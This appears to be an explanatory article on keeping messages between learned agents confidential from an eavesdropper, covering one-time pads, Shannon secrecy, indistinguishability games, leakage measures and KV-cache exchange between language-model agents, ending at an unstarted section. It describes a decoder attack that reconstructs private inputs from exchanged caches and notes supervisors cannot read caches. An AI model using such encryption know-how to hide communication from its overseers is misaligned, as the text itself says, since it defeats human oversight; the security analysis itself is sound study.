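# Keeping messages between learned agents secret from an eavesdropper

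## Who is hiding what from whom?

Confidential communication between learned agents is a problem in both cryptography and machine learning. Two computer programs exchange messages over a channel that a third party can read, and their designers want to keep the third party from learning anything it should not know. The programs are "learned" because their behaviour comes from a training procedure that adjusted them until they did some task well, rather than from rules written by hand. Examples include neural networks that cooperate in a game and language models that split office work among themselves.

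Designers can train agents to hide their messages by pitting them against another network that tries to read those messages. *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Abadi and Andersen, 2016) showed that neural networks can learn a form of encryption this way. Designers can instead give the agents a published encryption procedure, like those that protect web traffic. To judge either approach, we need to know who takes part and what each party can see.

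### Alice, Bob and Eve

Cryptographers call the sender Alice, the receiver Bob and the eavesdropper Eve. Alice turns a message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext and sends it to Bob, who turns it back into the plaintext. Eve receives the same ciphertext and tries to do the same. Bob needs an advantage, since otherwise Eve could do whatever he does, so he and Alice share a key, a piece of secret data that Eve lacks.

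In Abadi and Andersen's set-up, Alice, Bob and Eve are all neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Alice turns a plaintext and a key into a ciphertext. Bob turns a ciphertext and a key into a guess at the plaintext, and Eve must guess from the ciphertext alone. These functions work on decimal numbers rather than bits, so a learned ciphertext may contain 0.37 where a conventional one has a 0 or a 1. Eve's "goal" is shorthand for the direction in which training pushes Eve's numbers, since none of the three networks wants to keep or uncover a secret the way a person would.

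The designer controls only Alice and Bob, even when the eavesdropper is also modelled as a network. A real eavesdropper may be a network, a conventional code-breaking program, or a person with both and plenty of time.

Eve only listens. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, calls this a passive attack, in which the attacker reads traffic from the network but writes none. The guide usually assumes a stronger attacker, who has nearly complete control of the channel and can delete, change and forge messages. Passive reading can also lead to a more serious attack, as when an attacker copies a password from network traffic and later logs in with it.

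Alice and Bob need confidentiality against a passive Eve. One definition of *confidentiality* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology amounts to keeping sensitive information from unauthorized entities. Rescorla and Korver distinguish this from data integrity, meaning that the data Bob receives are the data Alice sent, and from authentication, meaning that the party at the other end is the intended one. A channel can have one of these properties without the others, but in practice they depend on each other. For example, a perfectly confidential message is of little use if Alice has unknowingly addressed it to the attacker.

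Confidentiality also differs from hiding that a message exists. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon distinguished "concealment systems", such as invisible ink or a message hidden in an innocent letter, from "true" secrecy systems, where the enemy can see and record the transmission but cannot learn its meaning. Shannon's theory covers only true secrecy systems, and the learned ciphers are of this kind. Abadi and Andersen do not require a ciphertext to look like random noise to Eve, and it may even carry a label that marks it as a ciphertext.

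"Eve" here always means an unwelcome third party, never a legitimate overseer, who has the right and the duty to check what the agents are doing. Keeping messages secret from that overseer would itself be a harm.

### The one-time pad

The simplest cipher that does the job rests on one operation on bits, called XOR (for "exclusive or") and written ⊕. XOR compares two bits and returns 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. To encrypt with a one-time pad, Alice lines up the plaintext with a random key of equal length and XORs them position by position:

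| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ciphertext | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Alice transmits 1101. Bob XORs it with the same key, 0110, and gets 1011 back. This works for every message and every key, because any string XORed with itself gives all zeros, and XOR with zeros changes nothing. If M is the plaintext and K is the key, Bob computes K ⊕ (K ⊕ M) = (K ⊕ K) ⊕ M = M.

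Eve has the ciphertext 1101 but not the key. For each of the sixteen possible four-bit plaintexts, exactly one key would have produced that ciphertext, so the one-time pad is perfectly secret if Alice and Bob picked the key uniformly at random.

A one-time pad is secure only if each key is used once. Suppose Alice sends a second message, 0010, under the same key, producing the ciphertext 0100. Eve can XOR this with the first ciphertext, 1101, to get 1001. The key cancels out, so 1001 is also the XOR of the two plaintexts. This does not directly reveal either message, but if both are ordinary English, it is often enough to work them out.

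The one-time pad does not protect integrity. An attacker who could write to the channel might flip the first bit of the ciphertext, making it 0101, and Bob would decrypt it to 0011 instead of 1011 with no sign that it had been changed. The attacker could do this without knowing any of the message. *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of the textbook *Joy of Cryptography*, lists other problems the pad does not solve, including how Alice and Bob come to share a secret key and how Alice could hide the fact that she is talking to Bob.

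### What Eve may know

In the example, Eve knew that Alice uses XOR, that the message has four bits, and that the key is random. Cryptographers deliberately assume that an eavesdropper knows this much. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns the method. Only the key has to stay secret. The designer must assume that Eve knows the method, but doesn't have to publish it.

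Joy of Cryptography gives practical reasons for keeping the key secret rather than the method. If secrecy depended on the method, a hundred pairs of correspondents would need a hundred different good methods. If a method leaked, its users would have to invent a new one instead of just drawing a new key. Outside experts also cannot examine a secret method.

Shannon assumed that the eavesdropper knows which system is in use. Real code-breakers often don't, but Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since any system becomes known eventually. Shannon also noted that uncertainty about the system can be treated mathematically as part of the key. If Eve cannot tell which of three ciphers Alice chose, that choice is one more secret setting with three possible values.

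Under this principle, a learned cipher's network counts as part of the method, even though no person can read a rule off its thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. Those numbers change only when somebody retrains the network, and every machine that runs the agent has a copy. If Alice and Bob use no separate key, they have what Shannon called a degenerate system, one with a single key, and anyone who obtains a copy of Bob has the same information as Bob. A fair test of a learned cipher therefore gives Eve copies of both networks and withholds only the key, which in Abadi and Andersen's design is new for every plaintext.

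Their experiment partly meets this standard. Eve never receives Alice's numbers directly, but adapts to the method in use by training on Alice's output, with the true plaintexts available to correct each guess.

### Training networks against each other

A network is a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The entries of the matrix and vector are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To train the network, a designer first chooses a loss function, which scores the network's performance as a single number, with lower being better. Eve's loss can be the distance between the guess and the plaintext, summed over the positions. If the plaintext is 1011 and Eve guesses 1001, the loss is 1. Blindly guessing four random bits gives an average loss of 2. Gradient descent then calculates whether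 slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times on fresh examples.

Adversarial training runs this procedure on two sides with opposed losses. One side is Eve, trained to bring its guesses closer to the plaintext. The other side is Alice and Bob, trained to bring Bob's guesses closer to the plaintext and push Eve's away. In its simplest form, their joint loss is Bob's error minus Eve's error. The two sides take turns training. Early on, Alice and Bob may learn a trivial scrambling that the current Eve cannot decode. Once Eve learns to decode it, the scrambling no longer gives them a low loss, so their parameters move on to something else. If training goes well, it ends with a code that depends on the key and that Eve does not crack with further training.

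The attraction of this approach is that the designer specifies an opponent and never has to specify a cipher. Relying on that opponent is also the weakness, because it is a single network with its own training history, while Kerckhoffs and Shannon had any possible opponent in mind.

### Where learned agents meet an eavesdropper

The question first came up among small networks sharing a channel. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes agents that each see part of a situation and earn a common reward, so they benefit from telling each other what they see. They develop their own code during training, and afterward they can send messages only over a narrow channel. Everyone on that channel is on the same team, so there is nothing to hide. The code has no key, and a listener with enough examples can learn it just as the teammates did, although it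 can look like encryption to a newcomer.

Put an opponent on the channel and secrecy acquires a price that one can measure. Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a chasing game with two predators and their prey. Each predator must catch one particular prey, but only its teammate can see which one, so each has to tell the other, using a message that consists of a single number. The researchers compared private messages with messages that the prey could overhear, and with two reference cases. Rewards are negative, and closer to zero is better:

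| What the predators have | Average reward | Average of each run's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sight of their own targets | −50.93 | −18.6 |
| Private messages | −64.49 | −17.6 |
| No messages | −119.81 | −43.6 |
| Messages the prey overhear | −129.20 | −24.0 |

At their peak, predators whose messages the prey can overhear do much better than silent predators and clearly worse than those with private messages. This ordering makes sense because the predators learn whom to chase, but the prey also learn who is being chased. On average, the overheard predators do slightly worse than the silent ones, but that difference is too small to rely on, given five training runs per case and standard deviations of roughly 70 to 76 for these two cases. The peaks vary far less between runs. Vanneste and colleagues also found that the predators developed a working code with and without eavesdropping prey,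 so the loss from being overheard does not come from a failure to communicate. The predators had no key or means of encrypting their messages, and the researchers suggest encryption as a next step.

Most of the practical stakes now involve language-model agents. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), every deployed system of such agents passes messages as ordinary text. A conventional cipher can protect this text, like any other string of symbols, as it travels between machines. However, researchers are experimenting with agents that send their KV cache instead of a written summary. As a language model reads, it computes internal vectors for each word or word fragment, called keys and values (these keys are unrelated to cryptographic ones), and consults them when producing later words. The KV cache is the stored collection of these vectors. An agent that receives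 it can continue computing as though it had done the reading itself.

The motive for replacing text is mostly speed. In a test in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters took a median of 73.2 seconds to generate three text messages. Sending caches instead, reduced to what the receiver needed, made the whole task 1.3 to 8 times faster and raised accuracy by 7 to 21 percentage points. However, *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which the cache-like channel matched text but never beat it, so it is still very uncertain whether agents will give up text.

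Agents that pass each other full caches send much more than they mean to. A full cache holds the sender's entire input and intermediate reasoning, whether or not the receiver needs them. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) points to a design for medical diagnosis across institutions in which hospital agents keep patient records local and relay only compact blocks of cache, with leakage an explicit concern. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct private inputs from the caches that agents exchange. When the caches were unprotected, the attack succeeded 87 to 89 per cent of the time across four test configurations with a small open model. A supervisor can notice a patient's name by reading a text message, but not by looking at a cache.

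A raw cache counts as plaintext even though people can't read it. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, while different models need a learned translation between them. An eavesdropper running the same freely downloadable model as the sender and Bob can therefore use an intercepted cache as easily as Bob can. Encrypting the cache in transit would prevent this, but it would not reveal tampering before encryption or after decryption. *KVMARK* (2026) treats cache integrity as a separate problem.

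Encryption would also not protect against one of the adversaries that Asif and colleagues mention. They list both logging systems that store the traffic and compromised agents. An outsider who reads the logs is Eve in the strict sense. But if the compromised agent is the intended receiver, the adversary is Bob, who holds the key, and Alice can protect the sensitive part only by not sending it.

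## What does it mean that an eavesdropper learns nothing?

The claim that Eve learns nothing applies to every eavesdropper in some set, and it gets stronger as the set grows. Shannon's definition covers all eavesdroppers, however much computing power they have. Modern cryptographers usually settle for covering those with feasible computing power. A designer who judges a learned cipher by training networks to attack it has covered only those networks.

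A small cipher shows how much these claims differ. Alice has a random two-bit message but shares only one random key bit with Bob. She sends the message unchanged if the key bit is 0 and flips both message bits before sending if it is 1.

| Plaintext | Ciphertext if the key is 0 | Ciphertext if the key is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 00 |

Suppose a "flip cipher" flips either both bits of a two-bit message or neither, and Eve sees the ciphertext 01. The plaintext must be 01 or 10, with equal probability. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so whatever Eve guesses, she will get one bit wrong on average, the same as without the ciphertext. But she now knows that the two bits differ. Whether the cipher keeps the message secret depends on the definition of secrecy.

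### Secrecy from every eavesdropper

Shannon represented an eavesdropper's knowledge as a set of probabilities. Before Eve intercepts anything, each possible message has some probability, called its prior. After she sees the ciphertext, she can calculate a new probability for each message. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the new probabilities equal the old ones for every ciphertext, whatever the priors were. By Bayes's rule, this is equivalent to a condition on the cipher alone, that every message must produce any given ciphertext with the same probability. Shannon anticipated the objection that Eve still learns that a message was sent. Alice can deal with this by adding a "blank" to the list of possible messages and encrypting it whenever she has nothing to say.

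The flip cipher fails. When Eve sees 01, the probability of the plaintext 00 drops from 1/4 to 0.

The size of the failure can be measured in bits. The entropy of a random quantity X, written H(X), is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. It measures uncertainty, and for n fair coin tosses it is n bits. Let P be the plaintext, K the key and C the ciphertext. H(P|C) is the average uncertainty about the plaintext that remains once Eve has seen the ciphertext, which Shannon called the equivocation. The mutual information is the amount by which the ciphertext reduces her uncertainty:

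I(P;C) = H(P) − H(P|C)

Perfect secrecy means that I(P;C), the mutual information between the plaintext P and the ciphertext C, is zero. With the flip cipher, Eve has 2 bits of uncertainty about the plaintext before she sees the ciphertext and 1 bit afterwards, so I(P;C) = 1 bit and the cipher is not perfectly secret.

No cipher with a one-bit key could have avoided this leak, because Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as messages. If there are n messages, any one key must turn them into n different ciphertexts, or Bob could not decrypt. Under perfect secrecy, each message must be able to produce every one of those n ciphertexts, since otherwise Eve could rule it out on seeing one of them. A message needs a different key to produce each ciphertext, so there are at least n keys.

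Entropy gives a version that also covers messages that are not equally likely. It takes three steps:

1. Eve cannot be more uncertain about the plaintext than about the plaintext and key together, so H(P|C) ≤ H(P,K|C).
2. Anyone with the ciphertext and the key can compute the plaintext, so the plaintext adds no uncertainty to the key, and H(P,K|C) = H(K|C).
3. Seeing a ciphertext cannot increase the average uncertainty about the key, so H(K|C) ≤ H(K).

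Together these give H(P|C) ≤ H(K). Under perfect secrecy H(P|C) = H(P), so the key must have at least as much entropy as the message. When the key is too short, the same inequality gives the minimum leak: I(P;C) is at least H(P) − H(K). For a message of two random bits and a one-bit key, the minimum is 1 bit, which is what the flip cipher leaks.

A fixed key therefore runs out as messages get longer. Shannon worked through a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same secret distance along the alphabet, on a passage beginning "creas" (from "increases"). There are 26 possible shifts. The table converts Shannon's figures for the remaining uncertainty into an equivalent number of equally likely decipherments:

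| Letters intercepted | Equivalent number of decipherments | Probability of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 | 4% |
| 3 | 4 | 11% |
| 4 | 2 | 37% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% |

For a single letter, the Caesar cipher is perfectly secret, because every letter can turn into every other with equal probability. After seeing the encrypted letter, an eavesdropper still gives the original a 3 per cent chance of being "c", the frequency of "c" in English. But by the fifth letter of a message, only one decipherment makes sense.

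Agents that exchange gigabytes would need gigabytes of fresh key to meet Shannon's standard. A weaker standard can allow a shorter key and still defend against unlimited computing power. In *How to Fool an Unbounded Adversary with a Short Key*, Russell and Wang accept that encrypting with a short key must leak something, and design ciphers that leak nothing useful for answering any given yes/no question about the message. This works only if the message is very unpredictable to begin with. Messages between agents often aren't, since an agent may report "task complete" thousands of times a day.

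### Secrecy from every feasible eavesdropper

The other way to manage with a short key is to assume that Eve's computing power is limited. She could find a 128-bit key by trying every possibility, but this would take about 10³⁸ attempts. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) turned this observation into a definition that cryptographers still use.

They were dissatisfied with the standard of the time, which required only that Eve be unable to recover the message. Their example was a card game over the telephone. A cipher might make it infeasible to work out which card a player holds but still reveal its colour, which would ruin the game. Other researchers had found that one scheme for playing poker this way leaked a bit about the hidden cards. The flip cipher has the same fault, since it hides each bit but reveals whether the bits match.

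Their remedy was a game. Eve chooses two messages of equal length. Alice tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it, and gives Eve the ciphertext. Eve then says which message it was. She can be right half the time by guessing, so her score is

advantage = Pr[Eve names the right message] − 1/2

A cipher is secure in this sense if every feasible Eve has a negligible advantage. "Feasible" means that Eve's computation grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length, such as its square or cube. "Negligible" means that, as the key gets longer, the advantage eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial in the key length. Goldwasser and Micali measured the gap between how often Eve answers "the second message" when the second was encrypted and how often she gives that answer when the first was. This gap is twice the advantage defined above, so the same ciphers are secure under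 both definitions.

Against the flip cipher, Eve chooses 00 and 01. The cipher can only turn 00 into 00 or 11, and 01 into 01 or 10, so she wins every time and has the maximum advantage of 1/2. If she chose 00 and 11 instead, her advantage would be zero. The definition lets Eve choose the messages because Alice cannot know in advance which distinction will matter to an eavesdropper.

Letting Eve choose the messages also exposes faults that random messages would almost never trigger. A cipher might apply a one-time pad to every 16-bit message except sixteen zeros, for which it sends a special marker. With random messages, the marker appears once in 65,536 transmissions on average, and I(P;C) is about 0.0003 bits. But if Eve chooses sixteen zeros as one of her two messages, she wins every time. Researchers who test a learned cipher only on random plaintexts could easily miss this fault, and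 it could matter because an agent might use sixteen zeros to mean "no".

The two-message game covers everything Eve might want to know about a message, though this isn't obvious. Goldwasser and Micali defined *semantic security*, under which seeing the ciphertext hardly improves a feasible Eve's guess at any fact about the message. A fact here is any function of the message, even one that is infeasible to compute. They proved that every cipher that is secure in the two-message game is semantically secure.

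To prove this, suppose Eve has a program that guesses some fact about the message from the ciphertext better than she could from the priors alone. Its guesses must depend on the message, because guesses unrelated to the message could not beat the best blind guess. So there are two messages for which the program's output frequencies differ noticeably. Eve can find such a pair by sampling, choose it in the game, and use the program's output to tell the two apart.

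Goldwasser and Micali studied public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the receiver can decrypt it. If a cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, Eve can encrypt both of her messages herself and see which result matches the ciphertext she was given. Encryption must therefore use fresh randomness, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

Eve doesn't have the key that Alice and Bob share, so she cannot encrypt messages herself. In one version of the game, she can submit messages and receive their encryptions under that key. This version, called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), covers situations in which an outsider can influence what Alice says. For example, if an agent reads incoming emails and forwards encrypted summaries, anybody can send it an email and observe the encrypted summary. Eve still doesn't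 alter any traffic between Alice and Bob.

These queries defeat a one-time pad that reuses its key, because Eve can ask for the encryption of 0000 and get back the key itself. They also defeat any cipher that uses neither randomness nor a changing input such as a message counter, by the matching trick described above. Abadi and Andersen left randomness out of their learned cipher, so it would lose this game if Alice and Bob reused a key, however well the networks had trained.

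The game is precise enough to run as software. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) had language models attack published ciphers in this way. A controller program holds the secrets and answers only the permitted queries, the model submits an attack script, and the researchers rerun the script with fresh randomness to see whether it still wins. A winning script proves that the cipher is insecure under the definition. However many scripts fail, showing that a cipher is secure still requires a mathematical proof, because the definition covers every feasible eavesdropper, including those nobody has thought of. For short keys, these proofs rest on hardness assumptions.

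### Secrecy from the eavesdroppers that were trained

Designers of learned ciphers usually have no proof of this kind, because they have no compact description of the cipher to reason about. They can instead test the cipher by fixing Alice's parameters, collecting many pairs of plaintexts and ciphertexts, and training one or more Eve networks to predict the plaintext from the ciphertext. They measure Eve's loss on fresh pairs and compare it with the loss of the best guess that ignores the ciphertext. If the two losses are equal, the cipher has passed a trained-eavesdropper test.

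Eve's accuracy has to be compared with that of a blind guess. If nine out of ten patients test negative, an Eve that gets 90 per cent of results right may have learned nothing from the channel, because always guessing "negative" would do as well. The accuracy of a blind guess is easy to calculate for random bits, but real messages require an estimate.

Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that modelling the adversary this way gives "much weaker guarantees" than cryptographic definitions. One reason is that a better Eve might exist. Another is that the loss function may not reward Eve for what she has learned, a problem that would remain even if the designer could train the best possible Eve. For example, if Eve's loss is the number of wrong bits, no Eve can do better than a blind guess against the flip cipher. The cipher therefore passes the test perfectly, even though Eve can win the two-message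 game against it every time.

Longer messages make this much worse. *The Henchman Problem* (Schieler and Cuff, 2014) considers an n-bit message encrypted with the same single key bit, so that Alice sends either the message or the message with every bit flipped. Eve's best guess still gets half the bits wrong on average, which is no better than chance. But she knows that the message is one of only two candidates, so the cipher leaks 999 bits of information about a 1,000-bit message. If she learns any one bit of the message from another source, she can recover the rest.

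The problem extends beyond one unusual cipher. Information theorists had long proposed using an eavesdropper's reconstruction error to measure secrecy when the key is too short for perfect secrecy. Schieler and Cuff (2012), in *Secrecy Is Cheap if the Adversary Must Reconstruct*, proved that Alice and Bob can push this error as close as they like to its maximum with a key of fixed size, no matter how long the message is. Their construction sorts the likely messages into small bins, with as many messages in each bin as there are keys. Alice announces the bin openly and uses the key to hide only which message in the bin she is sending. Eve therefore learns almost everything about the message. But if Alice fills the bins well, the messages in each bin differ so much at every position that Eve's best guess for each symbol is the same as it was before she knew the bin.

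In their 2014 paper, Schieler and Cuff tried to repair the measure by letting Eve submit a list of guesses and counting only the best one. If she gets as many guesses as there are keys, she can list every possible decryption and her error falls to zero, which takes only two guesses for the flip cipher.

A reconstruction error well below the blind baseline is good evidence that a cipher leaks, but an error at the baseline is very weak evidence that it doesn't. Designers can get a better test from the same networks by training Eve to distinguish the ciphertexts of two different plaintexts, as Abadi and Andersen suggest. An Eve trained on the plaintexts 00 and 01 would break the flip cipher completely once it learned to check whether the two ciphertext bits match.

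### How to measure a partial leak

A cipher can fail either Shannon's definition or the two-message game by a small or large margin. Learned ciphers often leak a little, so their designers need to measure how much, and the right measure depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

Mutual information is the traditional measure, but it can mislead because it is an average. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an example by the computer scientist Smith. In a version with a random 64-bit secret, one system reveals the entire secret if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. A second system always reveals the first nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first system and 9 bits for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. However, an attacker with one guess succeeds one time in eight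 against the first system and one time in 2⁵⁵ against the second.

*Min-entropy leakage*, which Smith proposed, is designed for this attacker. It compares the chance of guessing the whole secret correctly in one try with and without the ciphertext:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance with the ciphertext ÷ chance without it)

In Smith's example, the leakage is 61 bits for the first system and 9 for the second, which ranks them correctly. For the flip cipher, the chance of a correct guess rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so the leakage is 1 bit.

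Some attackers would be satisfied with part of the secret or a guess close to it. *g-leakage*, which Alvim and colleagues introduced, accounts for them with a gain function g that assigns each guess a value between 0 and 1, depending on the true secret. The leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's best expected gain with the ciphertext to that without it. Reconstruction error corresponds to using the fraction of correct bits as the gain. With that function, the flip cipher has a g-leakage of zero, since Eve can expect a gain of 1/2 either way. If the gain is 1 for correctly saying whether the bits match and 0 otherwise, Eve's expected gain doubles from 1/2 to 1, and the leakage is 1 bit. The measured leakage therefore depends on the gain function, and designers rarely know which one matches their attacker's goal.

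*Maximal leakage* removes that choice by taking the worst case. Issa and colleagues define it as the largest factor by which seeing the ciphertext can multiply the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret, expressed as a logarithm. It sounds impossible to compute, because there are infinitely many things to guess. They proved that it equals a short formula:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_c max_p Pr(c|p)

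The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over all ciphertexts, in which each ciphertext c contributes the highest probability with which any plaintext p produces it. In the flip cipher, that probability is 1/2 for each of the four ciphertexts, so the sum is 2 and the leakage is 1 bit. The n-bit version leaks n − 1 bits.

If a cipher's maximal leakage is ℓ bits, seeing the ciphertext multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing any fact about the secret by at most 2^ℓ on average. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, chooses what to guess after seeing the ciphertext, or gets several tries. Maximal leakage is zero only under perfect secrecy. It depends only on which messages are possible, not on how probable each one is. The cipher with a special marker for sixteen zeros has a maximal leakage of 1 bit but only 0.0003 bits of mutual information, because maximal leakage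 does not give the marked message less weight for being rare.

Suppose a learned cipher lets Eve guess each of 16 random bits correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The mutual information is less than half a bit for the whole message, but the maximal leakage is 4.2 bits, which means that Eve's chance of guessing the entire message has grown more than eighteenfold, from one in 65,536 to about one in 3,500. If the message is a password, maximal leakage is the relevant measure, and the low mutual information is misleading.

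Issa and colleagues also objected that nobody had explained what mutual information means for an attacker who is guessing. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) provided an explanation. It defines a family of leakage measures in which the attacker's reward is an adjustable function of the probability of a correct guess, and one choice of that function gives mutual information. Mutual information is therefore a legitimate measure for one kind of attacker, but it still isn't a worst-case bound.

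Cryptographers' advantage is a difference, while all these leakages use a ratio. If a leak raises the chance of guessing a password from one in a million to one in a thousand, the difference is only about 0.001, but the ratio is 1,000. Issa and colleagues prefer the ratio for secrets that are hard to guess. They also show that if the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, the difference is at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ). For the flip cipher that limit is 1/2, and Eve reaches it when she guesses whether the bits match.

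The main drawback of maximal leakage is the number of examples needed to estimate it, which grows roughly with the number of possible ciphertexts divided by the probability of the rarest plaintext. For 16 random bits encrypted as 16 bits, this ratio is about four billion, and adding one bit to both the plaintext and the ciphertext quadruples it. Measuring the maximal leakage of a large learned cipher by observation alone is therefore infeasible.

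#### Information that a given attacker can use

The measures so far, except the cryptographers' game, assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, so they are useless for ordinary encryption. If a long English message is encrypted with a 128-bit key, the ciphertext may determine the message completely. The mutual information between the two is then almost as large as the message's entropy, even though Eve couldn't read a word of the message with any feasible amount of computation.

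Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of predictors, which they call V. Each predictor in V takes a ciphertext, or nothing at all, and assigns a probability to every possible plaintext. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true plaintext. H_V(P|C) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve with the ciphertext, and H_V(P) is the lowest without it. The V-information is the difference:

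I_V(C→P) = H_V(P) − H_V(P|C)

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information if the set V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance explained by a linear regression.

The choice of V can hide a leak completely. Suppose every predictor in V assigns a separate probability to each bit and multiplies them together, as a network with one output per bit does. Against the flip cipher, the best such predictor gives every bit a 50 per cent chance of being 1, with or without the ciphertext, so the V-information is zero. A predictor that can assign probabilities to whole messages would give 1/2 to each of the two remaining candidates, and the V-information would be 1 bit. The choice of V also matters if Eve only has to predict whether the plaintext bits match. Logistic regression,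 which uses a weighted sum of the ciphertext bits, cannot do this at all, while a small network with one hidden layer can do it perfectly.

Unlike Shannon's mutual information, V-information about the plaintext can increase when Eve processes the ciphertext. Xu and colleagues give the example of a program that analyses English, which gets nothing from an encrypted text but a great deal once the text is decrypted. Low V-information is therefore reassuring only if V includes whatever preprocessing Eve might do. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's internal representation can hold a lot of information about something in a form so tangled that little of it is usable. A KV cache from an unfamiliar model may look safe for this reason until somebody trains a translator for it.

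If Eve's loss is logarithmic, the trained-eavesdropper test in effect tries to measure V-information. Asif and colleagues define the leakage from a cache this way, as the gap between the losses with and without it. Because training may not find the best predictor in the class V, the gap for a trained Eve is at most the V-information, apart from sampling error. The V-information is in turn at most the mutual information, as long as V contains a predictor that outputs the correct priors. The test can therefore give a lower bound on the leakage, but not an upper bound on what a stronger attacker could learn.

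In return, V-information is much easier to estimate than maximal leakage. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and that it is larger for richer classes of predictors. But their guarantee applies to the predictor in V that does best on the available examples, and gradient descent might get stuck before reaching it.

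V-information is also an average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes pointwise V-information, a version for single examples, which can be negative when the input misleads the predictor. Checking the largest pointwise values would reveal an exceptional message that an average hides, such as the sixteen zeros, but only if the message occurs in the test data.

For the two-bit flip cipher, the measures give these results:

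| Measure | Attacker | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Bit error | Wants as many correct bits as possible | None |
| Mutual information | Has unlimited computing power and wants less uncertainty on average | 1 bit |
| Min-entropy leakage | Has one guess at the whole message | 1 bit |
| g-leakage | Wants to know whether the two bits match | 1 bit |
| Maximal leakage | Could want anything and has unlimited computing power | 1 bit |
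| V-information | Can only predict each bit separately | None |

### From one link to a whole system

With many agents, Eve may read several links at once, and may see more than messages. A suitable standard is *noninterference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed in 1982 for computers shared by users with different security clearances. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means the second group would see exactly the same outputs if all the first group's commands were deleted.

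For communicating agents, the first group's commands become the agents' secret inputs, and the second group's outputs become Eve's view, meaning everything she can observe. With encryption, Eve's view can't stay identical when the secret inputs change, because even a one-time pad gives different ciphertexts for different plaintexts under the same key. But the probability of each view, taken over all random keys, can be the same whatever the secret inputs are, and a designer should require this. If the keys are short, the requirement becomes that no Eve with feasible computing power can tell different secret inputs apart.

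This standard is hard to meet because Eve also sees how the agents behave. In the chasing game of Vanneste and colleagues, the predators could encrypt their messages perfectly and still reveal their targets by running towards them. A designer therefore has to specify which disclosures are acceptable and require that Eve learn nothing else.

The eavesdropper's view also includes the combined traffic on all the links she reads, so bounding the leak on each link separately is not enough. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the secret 1011 through two intermediate agents. She encrypts it with a random one-time-pad key, 0110, then sends the key through the first agent and the ciphertext, 1101, through the second. Bob combines the two strings, called shares, to recover 1011.

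Each share on its own is a string of four uniformly random bits, whatever the secret is. If S is the secret and C₁ and C₂ are the shares, then I(S;C₁) = 0 and I(S;C₂) = 0. An eavesdropper on only one link learns nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power. An eavesdropper on both links can do what Bob does and learn all four bits.

Shannon's theory shows where the missing bits are. The information in both shares together is

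I(S;C₁,C₂) = I(S;C₁) + I(S;C₂|C₁)

The last term is how much the second share reveals about S to someone who already has the first, which here is 4 bits. An audit that checks each link separately measures I(S;C₂) instead, which is zero.

The total leak is at most the sum of the leaks on the individual links if the messages on different links are independent given the secret, as they are when Alice uses separate randomness for each. This holds whether the leak is measured by mutual information or maximal leakage. The two shares are not independent in this way, since anyone who knows the secret can compute one share from the other.

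Agents can also reuse a one-time pad by accident. For example, two agents on a team might use the same shared key as a pad to encrypt different messages of the same length on separate links. Each ciphertext is perfectly secret by itself, so inspecting either link alone would not reveal the problem. But together the two ciphertexts are as weak as any pair encrypted with the same pad.

Splitting a secret can also be a good defence if Eve can reach only one of the links. A claim of confidentiality therefore has to specify which links she reads, as well as how much computing power she has. For KV caches, Asif and colleagues distinguish the leakage from a single transmission from the leakage to an adversary who collects them all. This distinction matters especially for trained eavesdroppers, because a separate Eve trained on each of the two shares would learn nothing however long she trained,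 and her failure wouldn't show that the secret is safe from an eavesdropper who reads both.

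## How do neural networks learn to encrypt?

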